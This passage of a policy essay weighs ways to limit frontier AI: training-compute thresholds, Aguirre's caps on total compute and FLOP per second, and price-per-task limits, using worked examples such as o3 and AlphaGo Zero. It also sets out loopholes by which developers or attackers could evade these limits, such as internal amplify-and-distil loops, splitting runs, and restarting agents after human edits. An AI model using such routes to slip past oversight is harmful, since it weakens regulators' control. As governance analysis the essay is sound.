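Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold. The law would cover every model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of pre-training, and also any model above a smaller figure, such as 10<sup>24</sup>, that has been post-trained to use large amounts of test-time compute. This keeps the advantage that coverage depends only on how the developer made the model. But most leading models are now reasoning models, so the lower threshold would usually decide which models are covered, and the law would apply to many more developers. Ord also worries that the change would blur a clear boundary.

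Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert test-time compute into training compute and add it to the total. They start from the usual practice of increasing a model's size and its training data together, which implies a normal amount of compute per request for a model of a given size. Anything above that counts as excess. By their estimate, two or three orders of magnitude of excess are worth about two orders of magnitude of training, after which most tasks plateau. In their example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would normally use 10<sup>11</sup> per request, and its developer uses 10<sup>15</sup>. They credit it with two more orders of magnitude, which makes 10<sup>26</sup> and puts it over the EU's line. (They describe the excess as three orders of magnitude when it is four, but with a plateau after three the total is the same.)

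This would work best for a company that runs its own model and sets a maximum budget for customers, because a regulator could base the calculation on that maximum. A model with published weights has no such maximum, so it is hard to say when it has crossed the threshold and who would have to report it.

In mathematics and programming, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that five or six orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can improve a model as much as three or four orders of magnitude of extra training compute. To enforce a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a regulator would therefore have to monitor models trained with as little as 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. They acknowledge that this would be hard, since hundreds of models exceed even 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

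They also propose repairs for ways of making a model more capable before release. They wrote partly with an American executive order in mind, since rescinded, that did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Counting all of it would burden the many people who make small adjustments to published models, so they looked for the smallest amount that reliably adds capability. In published scaling data, a model's error varies by about 1% by chance, so they took a 2% reduction as the smallest clear improvement. Error in those data falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, which means that a 2% reduction takes

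0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup> ≈ 1.144

times the original compute. They round the extra 14.4% up to 15% and would count fine-tuning only above that share. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning works like more of the same training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which a different training objective greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, which their rule would ignore.

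Supporters of training limits propose two ways to cover distilled models. The law could cover any model whose teacher was above the compute threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or it could set the threshold ten times lower for distilled models, because distillation can save up to about 90% of the compute. New York's law originally had a clause close to the first option, but the state removed it before the law took effect.

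### Amplify, distil, repeat

In Ord's 10,000-fold example, the benefit of the extra compute ends with the task. The next user who wants an equally good answer has to pay for it again. A developer can avoid this by saving the answers and training on them, and Ord's other objection to training thresholds is that this process could be repeated many times:

1. Amplify the model by giving it much more test-time compute than usual on a large number of problems.
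2. Distil the results by training a model to produce answers of the same quality directly, without the extra compute.
3. Amplify the new model, which starts from a higher level, and carry on.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. It began with a randomly initialised network that took a board position as input and produced probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who would win. For amplification, DeepMind used Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring possible moves and replies. The search ran the network thousands of times, concentrating on moves the network rated highly, and so chose better moves than the network would have alone.

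Two copies of this combined system played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the games and the moves the search had preferred. The improved network guided the search in the next 25,000 games, and the cycle repeated. After 36 hours the system was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It plateaued after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation.

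By then AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. (A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one.) Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. The rounds of training had brought the network from no skill to that level, but test-time compute still mattered, since search added more than 2,100 points. Testing the network without search would have shown only the skill of a strong human player, even though the full system was the strongest Go player in the world.

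Go suits this method unusually well because the rules are exact and every game has a clear winner, so the system always gets a reliable signal. Language models can get a similar signal in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program. It is harder to tell whether an essay or a business plan has improved, and training on answers that only seem better could make a model worse. Ord writes that the process might also fail because each round needs a larger model or takes too long, or because progress stops after a few rounds.

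The evidence on whether developers do this with language models is indirect. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to create training data for o3, which would be one round of the loop. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company use the full loop successfully.

Ruiloba Portilla returned to the question in August 2026 and found the conditions for the loop in place. Models were shrinking by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, and smaller models are cheaper to run. The cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks at a given level of performance was falling by a median factor of 73 a year. Both trends make it cheaper to generate good training data. But companies that only wanted to serve their customers more cheaply would produce the same trends, and Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data cannot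 show directly whether anyone is running the loop.

If a company did run it, outsiders might not find out for some time. Ord notes that all of the compute would count towards the EU's threshold, but the Act requires oversight only when the developer places a model on the European market, so a company could go through many rounds internally first. MIRI's draft is stricter on this point because it applies to training runs whether or not anyone releases the result.

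### The loop under MIRI's post-training limit

A developer who started from an existing model would be subject to the limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", so a loop like AlphaGo Zero's, run as one continuous process, would probably count as a single run and have to stop at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

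The outcome is less certain if the developer generates the answers first and trains on them later. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, and a model that is only writing answers optimises nothing. Suppose that the model has 100 billion active parameters, that it writes 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens for each problem, and that the developer keeps one polished answer of 1,000 tokens. By the usual rules of 2 FLOP per parameter for running and 6 for training,

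- generating the attempts takes 640,000 × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per problem;
- training on the answer takes 1,000 × 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP.

Generation uses more than 99% of the compute. With 16 million problems, training takes just under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which needs no approval, while generation takes about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If generation counts toward the post-training limit, this one round exceeds the limit twentyfold. Otherwise, the developer can carry out the round without telling anyone.

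The limits also apply to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model, so a developer could follow one small run with another. Inspectors would have some grounds to object, because the draft's research rules cover training methods designed to evade the thresholds and methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models. Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, they could also refuse any technique not on the approved list. But the coalition would then be relying on restrictions on research and methods, because the FLOP limit did not prevent the repeated runs.

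Redrafting MIRI's definitions could close much of this gap. The EU already counts synthetic data and adds up all of a model's training, and MIRI's definitions could do the same. But inspectors would then have to find out which answers ended up as training data. Most of the loop would look to them like an old model answering questions, which the draft allows in monitored data centres.

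## The view that test-time compute must be capped

MIRI's draft limits training and leaves most use of existing models alone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, would limit both. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* contains the fullest proposal of this kind. In its policy chapter, *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025), Aguirre asks governments to set two hard limits on the AI systems they host:

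- at most 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in total behind any output, training included;
- at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s while a system is running.

The cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, which Aguirre thinks nobody could control. The essay compares people in charge of such a system to a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster. Even a well-run company would leave that person behind, so a system's speed matters as well as the capability it gained from training. Weaker AI would remain legal under a separate scheme of licences and liability.

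### What counts towards the total

An appendix to the essay, *Compute accounting technical details*, sets out which computations a regulator would have to count. The "compute causal graph" of an output is the set of all computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes the model's work on the task, its training and the preparation of its data. If another model produced some of that data, the computation behind that model counts too, and so on for earlier models. Anyone who leaves out a computation needs a clear reason to believe that it had no influence on the output.

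The appendix applies this definition to some common cases:

| Model | What counts as its training compute |
|---|---|
| Trained on human-made data | Its own training, as developers usually report it |
| Fine-tuned | The original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the new data |
| Distilled | Its own training and that of the larger model |
| Chosen by people from several trial models | Its own training, without the discarded trials |

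These rules would close the gap in MIRI's definitions. If the developer spends 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on generating answers and less than 10<sup>22</sup> on training with them, Aguirre would count both, along with the training of the model that wrote the answers. Every further round would add to the same total. A distilled model's total could never be lower than its teacher's, so the student of a model that took 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train would start from that figure, however little compute its own training used. But several hundred rounds of generating and training like the developer's would fit under Aguirre's cap.

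The count would also include all 1,024 of o3's attempts at a puzzle, because software chose among them and so any attempt could have changed the answer. Splitting the work into many short runs would therefore not help a user stay under a limit.

The amount of computation counted depends on whether a person or a program selects the model. If engineers train twenty models and keep the one they like best, the other nineteen do not count, but all twenty count if a program makes the choice. A developer might exploit this by having an engineer approve the model a program had already chosen. The exemption mentions only trained models, but someone who picked the best of 1,024 answers by hand could argue for the same treatment.

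The backward count also stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. Suppose a lawyer has one model draft a contract, rewrites the draft and gives it to a second model to check. Only the second model's computation counts. If the lawyer passes the draft on untouched, the first model's computation counts as well, including its training. Aguirre does not define a significant change, though whether a model's entire training compute is counted may depend on the definition.

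Web pages are a harder case because developers train models on text from the web, and other models wrote some of it. Under a literal reading of the definition, a developer who used a single unedited AI-written page would have to count all the training compute of the model that wrote it. Pages from ten models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each would use up the whole allowance before the developer had trained anything. A workable standard would therefore have to ignore small influences.

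### Quality, speed and numbers

*Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the book's account of three forms that a greater-than-human intelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

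The distinction helps to explain why one cap would not be enough. The cap on total compute mainly limits quality, since models have tended to improve with training compute. It does little to limit speed or the number of copies, because a company that has trained a permitted model can run it on as many chips as it can afford. Extra chips can make one copy faster, within limits, or let more copies work together, so a cap on FLOP/s limits both. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), the first version of the essay, argued that many highly capable systems, running fast and in parallel and sharing what they learned, would probably already be highly superhuman. A rate cap alone would not be enough either, since a developer could train an extremely capable model and run it slowly.

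Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually lead to the others. A fast enough ordinary mind, or a large enough group of them, could do the research that produces a better mind. So a government that controlled only quality would delay a quality superintelligence but not rule it out.

Together, the caps limit how long a system can work without people. At 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, a system uses 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 116 days. Training counts toward the limit, so a model that used half of it in training could work at full speed for 58 days. After that, its next output would be illegal unless a person had significantly changed the material it was working on.

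The number of copies that could work together under the rate cap depends on how much computation each one needs. Aguirre assumed in 2023 that a model needs about 7 tokens a second to keep up with human thought, and that GPT-4 would take 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s to do this. On those figures, the cap would allow between 10,000 and 100,000 copies. But they rest largely on leaked information that GPT-4 used 560 trillion FLOP per token. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter, it would then have had 280 trillion active parameters, 2,800 times as many as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o. The leaked figure is probably about a thousand times too high. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs only

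7 tokens per second × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token = 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s,

so about 70 million copies could work together at human speed without breaking the cap. If the regulator counted the top speed of the chips, of which they might achieve a tenth, the number would be nearer 7 million.

Adding more minds helps with some tasks more than others. In the reading-group guide's example, ten people looking up a fact on the internet are only a little faster than one. Scientific research divides up much better. If the copies were as good as human experts, a group of several million would come close to what Bostrom meant by a collective superintelligence, and the cap would permit it.

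A related problem is how to treat a data centre that serves millions of unconnected customers. Under the causal definition, each customer's answer has its own small compute count, because nothing in one conversation affects another. But Aguirre would approximate a model's computation rate as the total speed of the cluster that runs it. A regulator who relied on that approximation would treat a busy chatbot's many separate conversations as one very large computation.

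### The o3 run under Aguirre's caps

An H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at its top speed, so the rate cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s working as one system. Aguirre equates a hundredth of the cap with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which would have cost around $5 million. At that price, a B200 cluster at the cap would have cost about $500 million. The tenfold difference between the chips probably comes partly from less precise arithmetic. A legal cap would have to specify the precision, since the same chip can be ten times faster at a lower one. The 2023 essay suggests counting 16-bit operations.

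At its higher setting, the o3 preview used about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per puzzle over 13.8 minutes, or 828 seconds:

10<sup>19</sup> FLOP ÷ 828 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

This is about 8,000 times below the rate cap. The computation on one puzzle was also only a hundred-millionth of the permitted total.

Aguirre's estimate for the same test is much higher, at 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per question, which would put the run roughly 10 to 100 times below the cap. Aguirre also estimates that o3 would need about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, exactly the cap, to match human speed. On these figures, the cap would let one such system work about as fast as a person. If the lower estimate is right, it would let hundreds do so.

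The lower estimate, which is based on the number of tokens, is probably closer than a figure like Aguirre's, which would result from starting with the price. MIRI puts the cost of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at around a million dollars, so the $3,000 that ARC Prize first estimated for a puzzle would buy about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. But retail prices also cover profit and idle chips. And for 57 million tokens to take even 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, o3 would have needed about 9 trillion active parameters, which is hard to believe.

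Aguirre's limits used to be much lower. A revision of the 2023 essay gives an example with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, so *Keep the Future Human* raised the total tenfold and the rate by a factor of 10,000. The o3 run would have slightly exceeded the old rate cap, but OpenAI could have complied by spending 17 minutes on each puzzle instead of 14. Neither cap would have stopped o3 from scoring 87.5%, because a limit on FLOP/s only slows a computation and the limit on total FLOP is far too high to affect a single puzzle.

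Other parts of the proposal would have applied to o3. Aguirre sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. He gives o3 as an example of strong intelligence and GPT-4 as an example of strong generality, so o3 would presumably count as strong in generality too. Developers would have to register a system strong in two of these respects before training it. Before releasing it, they would need independent audits and an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level. Systems strong in all three would face stricter versions of these rules. Only a system that exceeded one of the caps would be illegal outright, until countries agreed to raise the cap.

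### A cap low enough to affect one task

A government that wanted to prevent results like o3's would need a much lower limit. If it allowed 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP of test-time compute per task, counted by Aguirre's rules but excluding training, a model with 100 billion active parameters could process 5 million tokens. This limit would rule out o3's higher setting but allow the lower one. It would also keep the models that AISI tested from finishing The Last Ones, which took them at least 30 million tokens.

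The limit would severely restrict people who give long jobs to agents but would not affect those who ask AI ordinary questions, because a typical chat answer uses a ten-thousandth of the limit. The software-rebuilding test that AISI cites used up to a billion tokens, 200 times the limit. AISI's shorter hacking exercises cost about $10 on average for 50 million tokens, and at that price the limit would prohibit any job that cost more than about a dollar. The regulator could not restrict hackers without also restricting programmers, since both use the same kind of computation.

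Hackers might even find the limit easier to comply with than companies would. The backward count stops whenever a person significantly changes the input, so an attacker could check the agent's progress every few million tokens, rework its notes and restart it. A company could not do this if it wanted its software to run overnight without supervision. Requiring human input fits Aguirre's aim of keeping people involved in what AI systems do, but it makes the limit a poor defence against people who misuse them.

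A low rate cap would affect users differently. At 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per task, the same model could still write 500 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read. The o3 puzzle would take 28 hours instead of 14 minutes. The billion-token software job would take at least 23 days, so the agent would lose most of its advantage over a human engineer, who needs weeks. An attacker willing to wait would still get the result.

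A cap as low as 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s would also cover home computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card in 2023, runs at 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, about three times that cap. Aguirre pointed out that the card was thirty times below a cap of 10<sup>16</sup>, so most buyers of computer hardware would be unaffected. Aguirre's plan needs the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because few others can assemble 100,000 chips. To enforce the lower cap, a government would have to monitor people who own a gaming computer.

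### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Aguirre accepts that progress will weaken the caps. One study the essay cites found that image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If the most capable AI systems improved as fast, then after five years developers could achieve with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP what now takes 10<sup>27</sup>. In that case, Aguirre writes, a fixed limit would not be useful for long, and governments might have to regulate capability or risk directly.

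Under the proposal, an international agency could lower the caps to keep up. In the 2023 version, it could only raise them, once researchers had shown that this was safe. Lowering them would be harder politically, because every reduction in the total could make it illegal to run models that companies were already selling. A cap tight enough to affect single tasks would need revising even more often. The price of matching o3's best score fell so sharply within a year that the computation required probably fell a good deal too.

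Chips are also getting cheaper. Aguirre cites a fall of about 30% a year in the cost of the same performance. At that rate, a $500 million cluster would cost $50 million after six and a half years, and many more organisations could afford one. Aguirre expects the rules to reach smaller and smaller clusters over time, perhaps down to individual chips. The monitoring is bound to raise objections about privacy, so Aguirre proposes letting the authorities see how much computation the chips did without giving them access to the data or the models.

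On improving algorithms and hardware, Aguirre replies that even a temporary limit would give people valuable time to learn more about AI and decide together how far to take it. That is a reasonable defence of a treaty that countries could adopt soon, but it is weaker if negotiations take a decade, because algorithms and hardware would keep improving in the meantime.

Even a current figure would measure danger imprecisely. Aguirre calls compute a "somewhat blunt tool" because it stands in for capability, which stands in for risk. The 2023 essay gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can but took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. A narrow system that was equally good at something dangerous would fall far below the caps.

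Aguirre defends capping compute because regulators can measure and verify it, and leaves finer distinctions to licensing and liability. By default, companies would be liable for any harm done by a highly autonomous, general and capable system, whether or not they had been careless. A company could avoid this by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it stayed at or below a tenth of each cap. The caps would be a last resort, and Aguirre concedes that they are unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless they are quite low.

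### Other proposals to limit use

Aguirre also endorses a more centralised plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would put all frontier development under one international body and rely on outright prohibitions, but he thinks it would take more political will. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines compute as the resources used to train, deploy and run AI, so a cap under that definition could also restrict use. MIRI has kept its focus on the scale of training. In the version they published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new capabilities or development methods could make the agreement less effective. A model that gains a great deal from test-time compute might be an example.

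*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a reason to think governments could limit use. Running frontier models, like training them, currently takes large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage. This leverage is strongest for a cap like Aguirre's, which only a company with a huge cluster could break. It would be much weaker for a cap low enough to block the compute o3 used on a single puzzle, which one chip could supply in about 32 hours.

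## The view that the limit should depend on price per task

Aguirre's caps apply to the computation behind an answer, but a legal limit could instead depend on what the answer costs. Legislators would name a dangerous task and a sum of money, and a system would be illegal if it could do the task for that sum or less. An obvious sum is what a human expert would charge, since most buyers would gain little from an AI that costs more than hiring the expert.

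Unlike the views of MIRI and Aguirre, this view has no draft treaty. New York dropped a cost test from its RAISE Act, but that test concerned the price of training a model, not of using it. The closest existing practice is ARC Prize's leaderboard, which plots each system's score against its cost per task. The leaderboard favours systems with a low cost per task, which a price limit could make illegal. ARC Prize regards efficiency as part of intelligence, and gives contest entrants $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. When it published the o3 results, it described cost as a first proxy for efficiency and expected the industry to look for a better one.

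### Fewer copies at a higher price

The case for such a limit concerns how many tasks a company can run at once. When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that there would be millions of copies. Ord points out that if the model needs 100 times more test-time compute to reach some level of ability, those chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at that level. A company with enough chips for a million ordinary tasks at once could run only 10,000 of these. If each task took 172 times as much compute, as with o3's higher setting, it could run about 5,800.

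Ord argues that if the first AI to match human workers got its ability from training alone, it might cost much less than they do. Its owner could make a large profit immediately, buy more chips and run more copies. But each tenfold increase in test-time compute can raise the price by up to ten times, so an AI that depended on such increases might at first cost more than the people it could replace. Ord suggests that policymakers and safety researchers could study such a system before it transformed the economy.

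This view is persuasive for harms that depend on volume. Suppose a fraudster wants to hold a million personalised conversations. At one cent each they would cost $10,000, which the fraudster could recover from a few victims. At $5 each they would cost $5 million, and most frauds would lose money. A limit based on price per task would prohibit the one-cent system and allow the $5 one, which is roughly what a government worried about mass fraud would want.

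### What one success costs

To apply the limit, a regulator would need a way to calculate the price of a task that the model sometimes fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, provide one. They divide the expected cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success.

A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $20. If it never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues compare the cheapest available model with a human expert, whose cost they estimate from typical pay and the time the task takes.

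An expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which would cost $2,400 at $120 an hour, a rate that Ord uses for software engineers. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so it would match the expert's price if each attempt cost $720 (0.3 × $2,400). AISI's shorter exercises cost about $10 on average with half the token budget, so each attempt at The Last Ones probably cost less than $720, in which case a limit set at the expert's price would have prohibited the model.

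Extra test-time compute often raises the price per solved task. Dividing the latest price estimates for o3 by its scores gives about $34 per solved puzzle at the lower compute setting and $5,200 at the higher one. Erol and colleagues found that taking a vote among many answers, or having a model revise its own, rarely improved results enough to justify the cost. A regulator who looked only at the lowest price per solved task would therefore tend to overlook abilities that a model shows only with a large budget.

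Using human experts' prices as the benchmark also causes problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on office tasks from 44 occupations, at less than 1% of their cost. Allowing for the failures, the cost per successful task is still below 1.5% of the professionals' cost. A general ban on AI that undercuts experts would have outlawed a product for making spreadsheets and presentations, so the law would have to list the tasks it covers. The human price would be hard to establish for many of those tasks, because an honest expert would refuse to help at any price and it is hard to find out what a criminal one charges.

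A model's cost per hour of human work replaced also depends on how long the task is. Ord calculated this cost for several models in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a chart by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour, the same as an engineer, on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate.

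The exact figures are doubtful. Ord notes that METR seems to have estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, an expensive model. The method also uses the budget needed to reach a given task length, which is probably higher than the cost of a typical successful attempt. But if the pattern is right, GPT-5 cost much less than a human on one programming task and the same as a human on another that took less than three times as long. A regulator would therefore have to specify the length of the test task as well as its subject.

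### A $100,000 attack

For some harms, volume hardly matters because one success is enough. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that a message or file is authentic). According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researchers designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

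Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage charges. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organise the project. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Users could compensate by doubling the key size, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) argues that this makes HAWK much harder to justify, because its whole appeal was its efficiency. The discovery did no damage, because nobody had deployed HAWK and its larger keys remain impractical to break. A single discovery like this about a widely used scheme could be very harmful.

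Mythos Preview would have been legal under a limit of $10,000 and illegal under one of $1 million, so its status depends entirely on the sum in the law. Comparing it with a human expert doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows how much it would have cost to have experts find the attack. $100,000 would pay someone $120 an hour for about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, but specialists had two years and did not find it. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert almost always succeeds, which is reasonable for exam questions but not for research.

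The model's own price is also uncertain. Cost-of-pass includes the cost of failed attempts, but the $100,000 covers only a search that succeeded. Checking the result also adds to the cost. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used encryption standard, for a similar sum. Anthropic reports that its researchers then spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the work and writing it up. At $120 an hour, 300 hours would add $36,000. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researchers could run it and see whether it worked.

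This also means others can reuse the discovery. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* describes code that runs in a few hours against a deliberately weakened version of HAWK. If people had relied on keys that weak, an attacker with the code could have broken one victim's key after another without paying for the discovery again. Over 1,000 victims, the discovery would have cost $100 per victim. A regulator would therefore get a price a thousand times higher by treating the discovery as the task than by treating each break-in as the task.

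An average price per success can also mislead, because an offender may succeed before spending that much. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would need 3.3 attempts on average for one success, but it has a 30% chance of succeeding on the first, so someone who could afford only one attempt would still be a serious threat.

Supporters of a price limit could answer these objections by setting different sums for different harms. The sum for mass fraud could be a few cents per victim, while the sum for designing a pathogen could be the most that any plausible offender might spend, perhaps many millions of dollars. That is sensible, but the second sum is a large budget, in dollars, for a capability test and is unrelated to what an expert charges.

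### How fast prices fall

Any dollar limit that legislators set would soon apply to very different systems, because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six tests. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4 had beaten its score on PhD-level science questions at 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching GPT-4's score on those questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the tests and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median was 200-fold when only data from after January 2024 was included.

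At the median rate of 50-fold a year, o3's price of $4,560 a puzzle would reach the $5 that ARC Prize paid people in

log(4,560 ÷ 5) ÷ log(50) ≈ 1.74 years,

or about 21 months. The actual fall was faster at first. A 50-fold drop would have brought the price to $91 after a year, but GPT-5.2 Pro got there for about $12.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading. Ruiloba Portilla's median of 73-fold a year includes them, because it is based on the full cost of running a set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. An average that gave more weight to the trends that fitted the data most closely was 32,000-fold a year, mostly because of one score level where the trend began with the very expensive o1. Without that level, the weighted average was 27-fold.

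*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also used the full cost of running a test and found that prices fell more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. It had many more models for each test than earlier studies, and its data did not include the steep declines of 2023. On the science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

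The choice of estimate greatly changes how long o3's result would have stayed expensive:

| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Time from $4,560 to $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slowest trend | 9-fold | 37 months |
| Epoch AI, median | 50-fold | 21 months |
| Epoch AI, fastest trend | 900-fold | 12 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | 73-fold | 19 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, weighted, without the o1 level | 27-fold | 25 months |
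| Ruiloba Portilla, weighted, all levels | 32,000-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, main result | 5-fold to 10-fold | 36 to 51 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores | 1.7-fold | 13 years |

The drop in the price of achieving high scores is the most relevant to a limit on dangerous abilities, and by most estimates that price falls quickly. A dangerous ability would be unlikely to stay expensive for three years.

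The prices of the best models at any moment have not fallen in this way. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices overall had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, while the prices of flagship models showed almost no steady decline. One reason is that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of testing new models had stayed level or risen, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. New abilities therefore tend to be expensive at first, as Ord expected, and then become cheap within a few years.

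Most of that fall comes from new models that match older ones at a lower price. The price of running one fixed model depends more on the cost of chips, which Aguirre estimated falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, o3's price of $4,560 per task would take 19 years to fall to $5. Under a price limit, the expensive model that first showed a dangerous ability could stay legal for many years, and the regulator would mainly ban its cheaper successors. By the time those successors appeared, every developer would know that the ability was achievable.

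### Whose price counts

Sellers choose their prices, so they could also choose which side of the limit to be on. Suppose the limit is $100 and a model can do the prohibited task with $50 worth of computing. The company could make the model legal by charging $150 for the task. The model's abilities would be the same, and anyone who stole the weights would still pay only $50. A rival that sold an identical model at a loss to attract customers would be breaking the law.

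It is hard to tell how much such decisions have affected the trend so far. Epoch AI thought that shrinking profit margins might explain some of the fall but found no clear evidence that they did. Any company can host a model with published weights, so these models tend to sell for close to what they cost to run. Gundlach and colleagues compared them with models that only their developers sell. In the middle range of scores, prices dropped suddenly for the developer-only models but not for those with published weights, which suggests that competition rather than better technology caused the drop. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips, they estimated that better algorithms reduced prices by about a factor of three each year.

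A regulator could estimate the cost of the computing instead of using retail prices. MIRI's figures imply about $3.50 per hour for an H100 chip, so the roughly 32 chip-hours o3 used per puzzle at the higher setting would cost about $110. The retail estimate was $4,560, about 40 times as much. If the law banned models that could solve such a puzzle for less than $1,000, o3 would be illegal based on computing cost but legal based on retail price. Computing cost is better for judging what a thief or a government could do with the model, but estimating it requires details that OpenAI has not published.

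Price per token is not a substitute for price per task, because it can rise while the price per task falls. OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, up from $10 for GPT-5.1, but reported that on several tests the new model reached a given level of quality for less money because it used fewer tokens.

Some buyers don't need good value. A criminal with a 10% chance of a $5 million ransom could spend $500,000 on the attempt and expect to break even. A government might pay far more for a military advantage. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the model's risks. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does. That exception is awkward for a price limit, because a developer that uses its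 own model for research pays no retail price and may consider almost any cost worthwhile.

A price limit would also favour the rich, because the most dangerous abilities would be legal only while they were too expensive for most people. Ord observes that people with more money can already get more capable AI, and that OpenAI charges ten times more for access to the versions that use the most test-time compute.

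### Indexing the limit

Legislators could write a formula into the law to adjust the sum every year. Linking the sum to wages or inflation would change it by a few percent, which would make little difference when prices fall 50-fold.

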